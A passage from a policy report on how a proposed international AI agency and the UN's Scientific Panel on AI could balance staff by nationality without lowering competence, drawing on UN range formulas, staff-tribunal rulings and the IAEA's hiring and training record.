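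Basing shares on budget contributions alone favours the largest contributors most. *Staff recruitment in United Nations system organizations* (Fall and Zhang, 2012), a study for the Joint Inspection Unit, found that the International Labour Organization sets its ranges this way, although it assigns one or two posts to states that contribute 0.2 per cent or less. In strict proportion to contributions, the United States would have 66 of the agency's posts and China 60. ITER, the international fusion project in France, also relates its members' posts to their contributions. Of all these formulas, strict proportionality comes closest to the distribution of AI talent by workplace, but it would give Kenya only about a tenth of a post.

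| Rule | United States | China | India | United Kingdom | Kenya | Tuvalu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN weights, 1988 minimums | 32–43 | 31–42 | 0–14 | 3–14 | 0–14 | 0–14 |
| UN weights, WHO's minimums | 32–43 | 31–42 | 4–6 | 6–8 | 0–2 | 0–2 |
| Contributions only | 66 | 60 | 3 | 12 | about 0.1 | under 0.1 |
| Limit of 15 per country | 0–15 | 0–15 | 0–15 | 0–15 | 0–15 | 0–15 |

Regional shares would let the agency choose among countries in the same region, so that a strong Ghanaian candidate could fill a place that no Kenyan had applied for. The World Intellectual Property Organization divides a quarter of its posts equally among seven regions and the rest in proportion to their contributions, according to Fall and Zhang. At the 300-post agency, each region would start with 10.7 posts, and one that paid 2 per cent of the budget would get about 15 in total. Under the UN formula, Africa's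 54 states would get almost 34 posts from membership alone. The WIPO formula therefore favours regions with few members and large contributions, and Africa would get more posts under the UN's.

Fall and Zhang list six organisations that have no formula, including the International Telecommunication Union and the Universal Postal Union, and acknowledge that quotas may be difficult in small organisations because they have so few posts. Those two unions prefer candidates from poorly represented regions when other qualifications are equal. This lets recruiters give the most weight to competence, but it favours countries whose candidates already do well in selection. Even at the Secretariat, which has a formula, Africans made up 27 per cent of applicants for professional posts in 2010 but 13.3 per cent of those selected.

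A plain limit per country is easier to apply. At the Postal Union, no two senior staff (grades P-5 to D-2) may come from the same country. A limit of 15 people per country at the 300-post agency would guarantee at least 20 nationalities and hold the United States and China to a combined 10 per cent of the staff. Countries with a fair number of experts and a modest share of the budget, such as South Korea, Singapore and India, would gain most. Poorer countries would gain only if the agency recruited there. A limit also works within a single team, where the UN formula does not. Allowing at most six people per country in a team of 60 would guarantee at least ten nationalities. A country limit combined with a minimum for each region would probably suit a small agency better than any version of the desirable ranges.

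### How well the Secretariat does

At the end of 2025, 65 per cent of member states were within their range at the UN Secretariat, 12 per cent were overrepresented, 13 per cent were underrepresented and 10 per cent were unrepresented, according to UN-Habitat's *Recruitment, equitable geographical distribution and gender parity* (2026). Two years earlier, 103 of the 193 states (53 per cent) were within range.

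Much of that improvement probably came from the new rules. The United Nations reported that the number of staff who count towards their country's representation rose from 3,154 to 3,901 in January 2024, when it began to count more posts, and had barely changed by November, at 3,898. The limits were also wider than before during those eleven months, and by November 122 states were within range. Vacant geographical posts had meanwhile risen from 365 at the end of 2023 to 929.

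An earlier change shows how much the figures depend on which staff are counted. In 2010 the Assembly decided that most staff would count only while they held a geographical post. According to the United Nations, the number of underrepresented states rose from 31 to 56 within a year, mainly because it had recorded some staff as "geographically undefined".

The largest shortfalls are in major economies. In October 2024 China needed 261 more people to reach the lower limit of its staffing range, Japan 120 and the United States 108. Kenya was 66 above its upper limit and Italy 44. The Assembly has encouraged the Secretary-General to bring every state up to its range by 2030.

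Staff cuts make it harder to correct a geographic imbalance, because an organisation that is barely hiring has few chances to do so. The UN's 2026 budget largely follows a plan to reduce staffing by nearly 19 per cent, according to the United Nations' *Fifth Committee Approves $3.45 Billion Proposed Budget for 2026, Reflecting Deep Cuts*. The whole UN system's workforce shrank by roughly 12 per cent between 2024 and 2025, according to *51st Session of the High Level Committee on Management*, from FICSA, a federation of staff associations.

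Yet cutting posts can also improve the statistics. If geographical posts fell by 19 per cent, the base figure would drop from 5,100 to about 4,100 and every midpoint would fall by about a fifth. Based on its 2024 range, China's lower limit would fall by about 80 posts even if the UN hired no Chinese nationals. An AI agency that reported only how many states were within range could likewise show progress by cutting posts.

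### The argument over the next review

The Fifth Committee discussed staffing on 26 February 2026 with the next review of the desirable ranges in mind, and members disagreed mostly about which staff to count. The ranges cover only geographical posts, while some states want the UN to judge balance across the whole workforce, which they call equitable geographical representation.

Angola, speaking for the African Group, called for balance across all sources of funding, a larger base figure, and concrete options in time for the Assembly's 82nd session, which opens in 2027, according to UN Transcripts' *Fifth Committee, 22nd plenary meeting* (2026). Russia complained that the Secretary-General's report on staffing reform covered only the ranges, and asked for attention to both measures when posts are abolished.

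The Group of 77 (2026), speaking for developing countries and China, was more cautious. It welcomed the fall in underrepresented states from 37 to 25, and in unrepresented states from 20 to 19, between December 2020 and November 2025. It worried about vacant posts and how few people from unrepresented states apply. It wanted managers held to account and supported reporting against a target that half of those selected should come from unrepresented and underrepresented states. It did not ask for new weights, which is unsurprising because China's share grows with its contributions, while many other members would gain from a heavier membership factor.

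The European Union defended the existing approach in its *EU Statement* (2026), which calls for wide recruitment based on "the well-implemented system of desirable ranges". The United States had taken a harder line a year earlier. According to a United Nations meeting summary, its delegate promised to defend the ranges against a "vague, discriminatory and deeply flawed concept" of geographic representation.

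The transcript of the February debate is machine-generated and carries a warning about errors. It renders the UN80 reform programme as "UN8" and "UNHD", and "gender balance" in the Group of 77's remarks as "gender violence". On geography, it matches the substance of the official texts of the Group of 77 and the European Union, although the Group's delegate read a shortened version without the figures. The transcript is the only source used here for the African and Russian positions, so their general direction is more reliable than their exact wording.

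The dispute over which staff to count would matter even more at an AI agency. Governments and foundations might pay for some of its specialists through voluntary donations, and most UN organisations leave such posts out of their ranges. WHO was the exception in 2002, when about a third of the posts it counted were funded from outside the regular budget. If an AI agency also left these posts out, it could report a balanced staff even if its donor-funded evaluation team came from two or three countries.

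## Filling technical posts without lowering the standard

Any formula for national shares sets totals, but recruiters fill posts one at a time. Article 101(3) of the UN Charter ranks competence above geography, but it doesn't specify when in the process recruiters may consider a candidate's nationality. UN tribunals have settled much of that question in cases brought by unsuccessful candidates. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, shows what a technical agency can achieve under almost the same rule.

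### From advertisement to appointment

To hire an engineer to audit data centres, for example, an agency writes a job description, advertises the post, screens the applications and draws up a shortlist. A panel then tests and interviews the shortlisted candidates, and the head of the agency chooses from those the panel recommends. Nationality can be considered at several points. Recruiters can look for applicants in underrepresented countries, check that the shortlist includes some of them, or give weight to nationality when several candidates have met the standard. They can also reserve the post for one country or region before anyone applies.

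Outreach interferes least with merit, because it only adds candidates, and unrepresented states most obviously lack it. Nationals of the 21 states then unrepresented made up 0.3 per cent of applicants for professional posts at the UN Secretariat, according to the United Nations' *Ways forward in the implementation of human resources management reforms* (2022). Nationals of underrepresented states submitted 16.8 per cent of applications in 2020 and won 19.7 per cent of the posts, so they did slightly better than average once they applied. The International Civil Aviation Organization reported that nationals of unrepresented and poorly represented states were about 30 per cent of applicants and 30 per cent of outside appointees. In both organisations, a shortage of applicants held these countries back more than selection did.

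That isn't true of every region. At the Secretariat, 2.5 per cent of African applicants were shortlisted, compared with 5.2 per cent of Latin American and Caribbean applicants. At the assessment stage, a candidate from the Western group of states was 2.9 times as likely to be recommended as an African candidate and 1.4 times as likely as a Latin American one. The two stages combined made a Latin American applicant roughly four times as likely as an African applicant to be recommended. More advertising in Africa would do little to close that gap.

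We can't tell from these figures whether the African candidates were weaker or the tests measured their strengths less accurately. The United Nations concluded that its hiring process was at fault, based partly on interviews and focus groups with 52 recruiters, managers, applicants and others. The process relied too heavily on degrees and years of experience, and the interviews tended to favour people who knew how international organisations describe a job. The application form alone could take more than two hours to complete. The UN planned to replace much of this by 2026 with tests of the skills each job needs.

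An AI agency has even more reason to do the same. The most useful experience in AI is only a few years old, so requiring ten years' work or a doctorate would exclude many of the best candidates from every country. The agency could instead give applicants a flawed evaluation of a model and ask them to find the flaw. Unlike adjusting national shares, a test like that can both raise the standard and widen the field of candidates.

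The UN also presses managers when they select candidates. Heads of department have pledged to fill at least half of their vacancies in geographical posts with people from unrepresented and underrepresented states, according to *Geographical diversity*, part of a UN manual. In 2020 only about 20 per cent of the people selected for professional posts came from those states, though that figure includes non-geographical posts. With so few applicants from these states, managers could reach 50 per cent only by favouring them very strongly, and the law limits how far they may do so.

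### What "paramount" and "due regard" allow

The case that set the limit concerned the post of director of the UN's recruitment division. A staff member named Estabial applied, but the personnel office ruled him out because it had reserved the post for candidates from French-speaking African countries. The UN Administrative Tribunal, then the organisation's staff court, decided in his favour in June 1983, according to the United Nations yearbook of legal decisions (1983). The judges accepted that seeking a wide geographical basis was legitimate, but held that the Secretary-General could not make it the paramount consideration in place of the one set by the Charter. They ruled that Estabial had a right to compete for the post, without deciding whether he was the best candidate.

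In 1991 the same court dealt with a less obvious way of reserving a post. A Ukrainian branch head in the UN's Centre against Apartheid was about to retire, and the UN wanted to replace him with another Ukrainian. Araim, a senior officer in the branch who had joined the UN from the Iraqi government, asked for the chance to apply. General Assembly resolution 35/210 of 1980 supported both sides. Blue Smoke's *Ringfencing and the General Assembly* (2023) records that, under the resolution, no post is the exclusive preserve of any state. But the resolution also let the UN replace a departing official with someone from the same country where this was necessary to protect states whose nationals mostly served on fixed-term contracts.

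The UN Administrative Tribunal's *Judgement No. 533* (1991) accepted that the UN could choose a Ukrainian, but required it to give every eligible candidate full and fair consideration. One candidate, Araim, did not receive this, because he could have won the post only if no satisfactory Ukrainian had been found. These positions are hard to reconcile. The most workable reading is that nationality may be a deciding factor in the final choice, but may not determine at the start whose applications are seriously considered.

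Recent cases have given managers more discretion, provided they are consistent. The UN Conference on Trade and Development cancelled one recruitment and readvertised the post because the first round had done too little for gender and regional balance. The UN Appeals Tribunal rejected a candidate's challenge in *2022-UNAT-1252, Alejandro Izurieta Canova* (2022). It held that the cancellation was a rational way to pursue a legitimate policy, even though the vacancy notice had mentioned neither gender nor regional balance.

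The UN was less successful in *Mita Hosali v. Secretary-General of the United Nations* (2025), decided by the UN Appeals Tribunal. Two candidates had met all the requirements to run the UN's news media division: Hosali, an Indian who had joined the organisation in 1982, and a British man from outside it. In its notes, the panel praised him as "Brit, male, Geo diversity, other D-2" but gave Hosali no credit for being Indian or a woman, although the department had more men than women. The Tribunal held that managers may take geography into account but don't have to, and that if they do, they must apply it evenly to all candidates. "Due regard" therefore doesn't entitle a candidate from a poorly represented country to preference, only to have geography considered in the same way for her as for her rivals.

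The African Union Administrative Tribunal also treats competence, efficiency and integrity as paramount and lists geography as an additional consideration, alongside gender parity and the interests of existing staff.

Under these rulings, an AI agency could search wherever it liked, restart the search if the field was too narrow, and prefer one nationality among people who had met the standard, but it could not reject a qualified applicant at the outset because of her nationality. A limit on staff from each country would otherwise suit a small agency well, but it would exclude qualified applicants in this way once their country had filled its places. The agency's founders would therefore be wise to put the limit in the treaty. In Estabial's case, the judges objected to a Secretary-General changing the Charter's conditions on his own authority, and an agency head who set a limit without treaty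 authority would be open to the same objection.

The treaty could also allow for an unbalanced start. The European Patent Organisation had to hire many Germans when it opened, so for a limited period it required fewer years of experience from other nationalities for recruitment and promotion. It denied Spangenberg, who had come from the German Patent Office, a promotion that an equally senior colleague of another nationality could have had. The International Labour Organization's tribunal, which hears staff cases from many organisations, called promotion by nationality a serious offence against equal treatment that organisations should generally avoid. According to the United Nations yearbook, it nevertheless allowed this scheme because the circumstances were unusual and the period was strictly limited. The judges also said that international organisations may set quotas for recruitment.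 An AI agency that began with many Americans and Chinese might use the same argument, but it would be lowering an entry requirement for some nationalities, which it could hardly accept for its evaluators.

The courts enforce these rules weakly. Estabial received two months' salary, part of it for delays in hearing his appeal, and Araim received $5,000. Hosali won compensation but not the post, because more than two years had passed and the British director already held it. An agency that reserved posts unlawfully would pay modest sums and keep the people it had appointed. If the founders want competence to come first, they can't rely on lawsuits and would need someone inside the agency to check each choice before the appointment.

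### Posts outside the count

The Charter's rule on competence and geography applies to all UN staff, including the translators, support staff and donor-funded specialists whom the UN leaves out when it measures a country's representation. The exemption for language posts is easy to defend because most people who can translate professionally into Arabic come from Arab countries, and dividing those posts among 193 states would produce bad translations.

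Governments have far more reason to care who evaluates an AI model than who translates a document. Delegates can check a translation against the original, and translators rarely decide anything. An evaluation may determine whether governments restrict a company's model, and few governments could repeat it. Founders of an AI agency might want to exempt evaluators because their skill, like translators', is unevenly spread, but that is a weaker reason for exempting evaluators than for exempting translators.

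The IAEA's practice is mixed. It lists the nationalities of its consultants, who are not staff, separately. According to *Staffing of the Agency's Secretariat* (2025), 122 of the 280 consultants on its regular budget in June 2025 (43.6 per cent) came from developing countries. That share is higher than among staff, and Indians were the largest group, so the IAEA has not used consultancies to hire more people from rich countries. However, its nationality figures for staff omit people on temporary or voluntarily funded contracts, although its figures for the proportion of women include them.

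Governments can also pay for junior professional officers, young people whose experience at the IAEA will make them stronger candidates for regular posts later. The IAEA had 57 of these officers between mid-2023 and mid-2025. Sixteen governments have agreements to provide them, including China, Russia, Saudi Arabia, the United States and several European countries, but none are in Africa or Latin America. An AI agency would probably receive many such offers from governments and perhaps from companies. Publishing the nationality of all staff and who pays them, whatever their contract, would take little effort and would make exempt posts much less useful for avoiding the rules.

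### The IAEA's record

Article VII.D of the IAEA's Statute is clearer than the UN Charter about which hiring aim comes first. It makes geographical spread "subject to" the paramount aim, which includes "technical competence". It also requires the agency to pay due regard to members' contributions, so the IAEA judges whether a region has enough staff by comparing its share of posts with its share of the budget. On this test, the regions that fell short in 2025 were the Far East, by 52 people, and North America, by 31. Africa had 11.5 per cent of the staff and did not count as underrepresented.

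On 1 June 2025 the IAEA had 1,136 regular professional staff from 108 of its 180 member states. Of those 108 states, 18 had only one staff member each, and the other 72 member states had none. The ten most represented nationalities made up 45 per cent of the total. Professional grades run from P-1 to P-5, with directors and deputy directors general above them.

| Country | Staff | Directors and above | P-5 | P-4 | P-3 and below |
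|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 98 | 9 | 23 | 42 | 24 |
| France | 69 | 6 | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| Austria | 62 | 0 | 3 | 19 | 40 |
| United Kingdom | 61 | 3 | 15 | 24 | 19 |
| Russia | 44 | 2 | 6 | 16 | 20 |
| China | 39 | 4 | 8 | 15 | 12 |
| India | 37 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 27 |
| South Africa | 20 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Kenya | 17 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| All countries | 1,136 | 56 | 238 | 420 | 422 |

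A country can have many staff but little influence if most of them are junior. India has almost as many staff as China, but 73 per cent of Indian staff work at P-3 or below, compared with 31 per cent of Chinese staff and 24 per cent of American staff. Austria's staff are also mostly junior, and their number is probably due in good part to the IAEA being located there. Developing countries as a group don't show this pattern. Their share of senior staff rose from 27.8 to 32.7 per cent in two years, close to their 34.9 per cent share of all regular professional staff.

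In 2023 the IAEA's General Conference, where all member states sit, asked the Director General to hire more people from developing countries and from other unrepresented and underrepresented states, especially for senior posts and posts requiring specific skills. It told the IAEA to use retirements and staff rotation as opportunities to do this, to hold recruitment events, and to give due consideration to geography when hiring consultants. As the IAEA described it, the request was for more effort and set no target number or deadline.

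Over the next two years, 81 of the 175 people appointed to regular posts came from developing countries. But others left, so the total from those countries rose by only 11, from 386 to 397. Their share rose by 2.5 percentage points, mainly because the whole staff shrank. If the staff had stayed the same size, the share would have risen by about one point.

Applications to the IAEA from unrepresented and underrepresented states rose by about 40 per cent, but the number of these applicants whom panels recommended rose by only a fifth, from 109 to 131. The IAEA then offered jobs to 41.2 per cent of those recommended, up from 21.1 per cent, which means about 54 offers instead of 23. It seems to have given more weight to nationality mostly when choosing among people whom a panel had already found suitable, which is when the UN's tribunals allow it. The IAEA doesn't explain the higher offer rate,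 so other causes are possible.

The IAEA's outreach was weaker. Staff made recruitment visits, in person or online, to 15 countries, all in Europe, North America or East and South-East Asia. They went only where the country invited them and paid, or where the IAEA was already sponsoring a meeting. Over the same period, about 90 per cent of applications from developing countries came from 44 of the 122 developing members, and seven member states had no applicants. An agency that relies on paid invitations and meetings it is already sponsoring will mostly visit countries whose engineers already know how to apply.

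The IAEA's hiring of women suggests what more determination could do. In 2020 the Director General set a target of equal numbers of women and men in professional posts by 2025, and women held 51.3 per cent of those posts in June 2025, according to the IAEA's *Women in the Secretariat* (2025). Recruiters had screened more than 4,500 women's online profiles and urged them to apply. A fellowship programme with €16.2 million in pledges had chosen 760 women from 129 countries since 2020. Of the 175 people appointed to regular posts between 2023 and 2025, 148 were women. A dated target, active searching and money for training can change the make-up of a technical staff within about five years. Geographic balance is harder to achieve, because the IAEA can find women in any country that has nuclear engineers, but some countries have hardly any nuclear engineers to recruit.

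### Teaching people to inspect

The IAEA has tried to train candidates from such countries since 1983 through its Safeguards Traineeship. Safeguards are the IAEA's checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The traineeship aims to prepare young graduates to work as inspectors, either at the IAEA or at their own country's nuclear authority. The IAEA's *Safeguards training* describes states with little or no nuclear industry as the main concern.

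The next course starts in February 2027 and lasts about eight months, according to the IAEA's *2027 Safeguards Traineeship Programme*, though the IAEA also says the traineeship lasts ten months. The course has at most nine places. Applicants need a degree in a relevant science or branch of engineering, good English and a nomination from their government. Two years of related work or postgraduate study helps. The selection committee prefers people from countries that are underrepresented at the IAEA or that have no nuclear fuel cycle or a limited or expanding one.

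Trainees study nuclear physics, radiation protection, and how reactors and the fuel cycle work, and then the principles and procedures of safeguards. They spend most of their time in Vienna and some of it at nuclear sites. The IAEA pays their fares and insurance, plus about €3,000 in the first month and €2,050 a month after that. It asks them not to bring their families, which must put off some candidates with children. Before they start, they and their governments acknowledge in writing that the course does not guarantee a job. Afterwards they compete for vacancies like everyone else, so the programme helps poorly represented countries without lowering the standard for appointment.

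The programme's effect on the IAEA's staff is hard to judge, because none of the agency's accounts of it gives the number of people trained since 1983 or the number later hired. At nine trainees a year, the total would be about 400 by 2027. The safeguards department had about 275 inspectors in 2022, according to the IAEA Bulletin's *Safeguards* (2022), so 400 trainees would be a useful number, but only if the IAEA hired a fair proportion of them. Thirty of the department's professional staff will reach retirement age between 2025 and 2027, so even a class of nine could fill a noticeable share of the vacancies. An AI agency that set up such a programme should record from the start where each trainee goes.

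New inspectors take a different course. It lasted three months when the IAEA described it around 2010, included written and oral exams, and ended with a practice inspection at a working nuclear power plant. The 13 recruits in the class it described already had nuclear experience but needed to learn the law, equipment and methods of inspection. A Mexican recruit had worked for his country's nuclear regulator, an Indonesian had spent 20 years at his national atomic agency, and a Nigerian had worked for British Nuclear Fuels.

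The IAEA spends about eight months giving a graduate the background and about three months training an experienced specialist as an inspector. Both courses depend on access to working nuclear sites. An AI agency could arrange similar training for data-centre audits, since many countries have data centres. But trainee evaluators would need to work on frontier models inside the companies that build them, or in one of the few government institutes that test them. Those companies would have to agree, and would have commercial and security reasons to refuse.

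### Three kinds of post at the 300-post agency

How much geographic balance the agency could achieve depends on how many of its posts need experience that only a few companies can provide. No one has published a staffing plan for such an agency, so this split is an assumption. Sixty posts go to people with frontier experience: 45 evaluators, ten inspectors who can recognise a large training run, and five people who set technical thresholds. Ninety posts need general machine-learning skill, for tasks such as building test software and analysing data-centre records. The other 150 go to auditors, electrical engineers, lawyers, policy advisers and administrators, whom the agency can teach what they need to know about AI.

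The agency could not fill many of the frontier posts from elsewhere in the UN system, so it would have to recruit from companies and universities. In *AI Governance Beyond 2025*, Goel, Nilkanth and Singh (2025) reported a widespread lack of in-house AI expertise in UN agencies, though they interviewed only three experts.

Suppose that one in ten of the 25,677 authors at the 2025 NeurIPS conference has frontier experience, and that one in twenty of those would accept a post and pass the tests. That leaves about 128 candidates. If their nationalities match the countries of first degree in the Carnegie Endowment's count, about 73 would be Chinese, 17 American and 38 from everywhere else. Without a nationality limit, the agency could fill all 60 posts twice over. With a limit of six people per country, the United States and China would provide 12 and the rest of the world at most 38, leaving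 at least ten posts empty. More would stay empty if India or any other country had more than six candidates.

The result depends heavily on these guesses. If one in ten of the experienced people were willing and able to join, instead of one in twenty, the agency could probably fill every post under the same limit. The starting figure is also rough, because it includes many students and leaves out company engineers who never publish. But more generous guesses would help Africa very little. If Africans made up the same share of the conference's authors as of the surveyed AI researchers (four in about 540), there would be about 190 African authors and, after the same two reductions, one candidate.

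The IAEA is a reasonable guide for the machine-learning posts, assuming general machine-learning skill is at least as widespread as nuclear expertise. Developing countries supplied 35 per cent of the IAEA's staff and 46 per cent of its recent appointees. Similar shares of the 90 machine-learning posts would be 31 to 42 posts. India alone could supply enough good candidates for all of these, so the limit per country would matter here too. About half of the teachable posts could go to people from developing countries, since they submitted 53.8 per cent of the IAEA's applications and the agency could train recruits who lacked a particular skill.

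| Kind of post | Posts | From developing countries | Chief assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier experience | 60 | about 15, mostly Chinese and Indian | Limit of six per country |
| General machine learning | 90 | 31–42 | Same shares as the IAEA's staff and recent appointees |
| Teachable | 150 | about 75 | Selection in line with applications |
| Whole agency | 300 | 121–132 | All of the above |

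If China is counted as a developing country, as it is in the IAEA's figures, the agency would draw 40 to 44 per cent of its staff from developing countries, a higher share than the IAEA's. But it could still have only one African, or none, among the people who judge frontier models. The agency should therefore publish its figures by type of post and by grade, as well as for the whole staff.

Training could narrow the gap slowly. If the agency wanted former trainees in 50 of its teachable posts and hired half of each class, it would need about 11 years with nine trainees a year. With 30 a year it would need between three and four years, and the stipends would cost about €520,000 a year at the IAEA's rates, before travel, insurance and teaching. The agency could also let its machine-learning staff work beside the evaluators for a few years and then apply for frontier posts. The ruling in Spangenberg's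 case would normally require it to promote them on merit alone, but by then many might well be the best candidates.

### Empty posts and lost experts

A geographical rule does most harm when it keeps an essential post empty. In June 2025, 199 of the IAEA's 1,335 regular professional posts (15 per cent) were vacant, up from 11 per cent two years earlier. The IAEA attributes the increase to a tight budget, not to a search for particular nationalities. An AI agency could have both a tight budget and trouble finding candidates of particular nationalities. It would be allowed to re-advertise an evaluator's post to attract a wider field, but each attempt might take months, during which companies could release new models that nobody had tested. A sensible compromise would be to re-advertise once and then appoint the best person available, of any nationality, on a short contract. If the treaty set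 the country limit, it would need to allow that exception.

Short contracts also create openings. Bryntsev and colleagues listed permanent contracts and routine internal hiring among the obstacles to geographical balance at the UN. At the IAEA, by contrast, 360 of the 1,136 professional staff are due to leave within seven years through retirement or the end of a final contract. An AI agency would have another reason to limit terms, because an evaluator who left a frontier company five years ago learned to test older models.

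Successful recruitment can also harm the countries that lose their experts. If the agency hired the only leading researcher The Economist found in Kenya, its geographic statistics would improve, but a ministry in Nairobi might have gained more from an adviser who stayed there than from a Kenyan in Geneva who was not allowed to take instructions from the ministry.

The agency could reduce the loss by letting some people work from their own countries, or by hiring them for two or three years and helping them return. The Safeguards Traineeship already prepares people for their national authorities as well as for the IAEA, so a trainee who goes home still serves one of its purposes. A guaranteed job at home would make it easier for mid-career staff to leave and to return. But if a government provided the guarantee, an evaluator might hesitate to report findings that her future employer would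 dislike.

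## Appointing an expert panel under a nationality limit

An expert panel can choose from many more people than an AI agency can, because panel members can usually keep their jobs and stay in their countries, while agency recruits would have to leave their employers and perhaps their countries. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is the first large test of a geographical rule in this field. No more than two of its 40 members may share a nationality. The panel reviews existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI, and reports each year to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting of governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups.

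Resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), sets the rules. Panel members serve for three years "in their personal capacity", so they don't speak for a government or an employer. They are not UN staff, and the resolution excludes anyone who is. Articles 100 and 101 of the Charter therefore don't apply to them, and neither do the tribunal rulings that stop managers from rejecting qualified applicants because of their nationality.

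Members also keep their jobs, including jobs at AI companies. Candidates must disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that might affect their independence, and appointees must keep their disclosures up to date. The resolution doesn't require the UN to publish these disclosures, although it does require donations towards the panel's work to be made public.

Because the panel meets mostly online, Joyce Nakatumba Nabende can serve on it while she continues teaching at Makerere University in Uganda. Her country gains a voice on the panel and keeps her expertise.

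### How the limit entered the text

Negotiators added the nationality limit late in the process. In February 2025 the UN's *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities*, a summary of the first consultations, proposed a panel chosen for scientific merit and geographical balance, with a committee to oversee the selection. Two weeks later the Group of 77 rejected the committee. It wanted a plenary of government representatives, officers elected by member states, and independent scientists in working groups, with "equitable geographical representation" at every level.

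The first full draft, in March, proposed two bodies as a compromise. The Secretary-General would appoint 20 experts to run the work, and the General Assembly would elect 40 advisers, divided equally among the UN's five regional groups. ICC (2025), a business federation, welcomed the small expert committee and asked that it include scientists from companies, where much of the expertise lies. In May a new draft replaced both bodies with one panel of 40, according to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025). A committee of 20, half of them chosen by governments, would appoint the panel's members.

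The June drafts dropped the committee. Instead, the Secretary-General would hold an open call and recommend a complete list for the Assembly to appoint. Negotiators then kept changing two clauses. The UN text of 4 June had no limit on the number of members from one country. The 24 June text added one, and the 17 July text based it on affiliation instead of nationality.

| Text | No more than two members of the same | Nominations given "due consideration" |
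|---|---|---|
| 4 June (rev 2) | no limit | Member states' and others' |
| 24 June (rev 3) | nationality | Member states' and others' |
| 17 July (rev 4) | affiliation | None mentioned |
| 26 August (adopted) | nationality or affiliation | Member states' |

Ten American universities could have supplied twenty Americans under the July text, while the late June text would have allowed a dozen members from one company if they held enough different nationalities. Preventing a few countries or a few companies from dominating a panel requires limits on both nationality and affiliation.

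The drafts don't name the delegations behind each change, but public statements give some idea of who wanted what. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for 134 developing countries, describes the main dispute in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Developing countries wanted governments to have more say in nominating experts and some role in guiding the panel. Richer countries "fervently opposed" any channel for government influence. Both sides wanted to protect the panel from large technology companies. According to the UN meeting record, the European Union's delegate told the Assembly in August that the bloc had consistently put the panel's scientific independence first.

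On this account, the July text was closer to what richer countries wanted because it removed the reference to government nominations. Limiting members by affiliation addressed both sides' concern about companies. The two ambassadors leading the talks, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025), sent out the July text as the final draft and gave delegations until the next afternoon to object. Someone probably objected, because *AI governance cooperation* (2025) lists a fifth revision from August, and the adopted resolution restored both the nationality limit and government nominations.

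Developing countries are the most likely source of both changes, though this is an inference. The Group of 77 told the Assembly at the time of adoption that it had stressed "meaningful participation in nomination processes", but it didn't mention a limit. A small European country could also have wanted a limit for its own reasons. Iran went further than the group and declared that member states should keep authority over the selection of experts, according to Rahimi-Midani (2025), in *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue, But Questions Linger*.

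### From 2,600 applications to 40 members

The open call ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025 and drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, according to the UN's *FAQ*. About one in 65 applicants was selected. The International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies reviewed the candidates, according to Particle.news' *UN General Assembly Approves 40-Member AI Panel Over U.S. Objection*. The same three bodies now provide the panel's secretariat, though the UN says that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work and that the findings need no UN approval.

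The UN says it assessed every candidate's expertise before compiling a list that was also balanced by discipline, gender, region and level of development. Apart from the fixed limit, the UN's tribunals require roughly the same order for staff. The FAQ doesn't break down applicants by nationality, so it doesn't show how many strong candidates the limit excluded.

The UN's *Panel Members* lists one country for each member. Thirty-four countries have one member, and China, Germany and the United States have two each, so the nationality limit can have affected only candidates from those three. The limit on affiliation also affected Princeton and ETH Zurich, a Swiss university, which each have two professors on the panel and could not have supplied a third.

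Of the panel's 40 members, 15 come from the UN's Western group, which includes Canada, Australia, Israel, Türkiye and the United States as well as Western Europe. Ten come from Asia and the Pacific, eight from Africa, four from Latin America and the Caribbean, and three from Eastern Europe. If the Assembly had divided all the seats equally by region, as the March draft proposed for the advisers, the Western group would have had seven fewer, Eastern Europe five more, and Africa the same number. A limit of two per country does little to reduce the share of a region with many rich countries, because each can supply at least one strong candidate.

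### Where the members live

The panel looks much less balanced by residence than by nationality. Kherroubi Garcia (2026), in *Tech Futures*, compared the countries on the UN's list with where members are based and found that more than half of the members live in Europe and North America.

| | By nationality | By residence |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 2 | 9 |
| United Kingdom | 1 | 4 |
| China | 2 | 2 |
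| Germany | 2 | 1 |
| Africa | 8 | 3 |
| Number of countries | 37 | 26 |

According to the UN's profiles, Hoda Heidari of Iran teaches at Carnegie Mellon, Alvitta Ottley of Saint Kitts and Nevis at Washington University in St. Louis, and Adji Bousso Dieng of Senegal at Princeton. The limit held China to two members by both nationality and location, because no foreign member lives there. It also held the United States to two by nationality, but seven more members work there. A nationality limit therefore restricts a country that attracts researchers from abroad much less than one that mostly employs its own citizens.

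Kherroubi Garcia sees the gap as a symptom of Africa's brain drain, but points out that people don't stop being Senegalese or Nigerian when they move, and that experience of several countries improves their science. This is a fair defence of the choice of members, but it justifies the statistics less well, because four members count as West African although none of them lives there.

Company ties also cross borders. Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at large American technology companies. The profiles list Girmaw Abebe Tadesse at Microsoft, Joëlle Barral at Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel at Meta and Silvio Savarese at Salesforce. They count as Ethiopian, French, German and Italian, respectively. Neither of the panel's two American members works for such a company. Tadesse, who runs a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya, is also one of the three members based in Africa.

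Two more members have strong links to companies outside the United States. Andrei Neznamov is a managing director at Sberbank, a Russian state-owned bank, and Jian Wang of China founded Alibaba's cloud business. The affiliation limit allows each company at most two members, but it doesn't cap the total number from industry.

### The vote of 12 February 2026

The Assembly appointed the whole list by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to the UN (2026) meeting record. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. America's allies, Russia and China voted in favour, according to AP (2026). The other 72 member states did not vote.

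The United States had asked for the recorded vote. Its delegate objected to the panel "as currently constituted", but her reasons concerned the UN's powers rather than the panel's members. She called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and said the UN should concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not try to regulate technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. A more generous nationality limit would not have met this objection. The two Americans joined the panel anyway, since members serve in a personal capacity and don't need their government's support.

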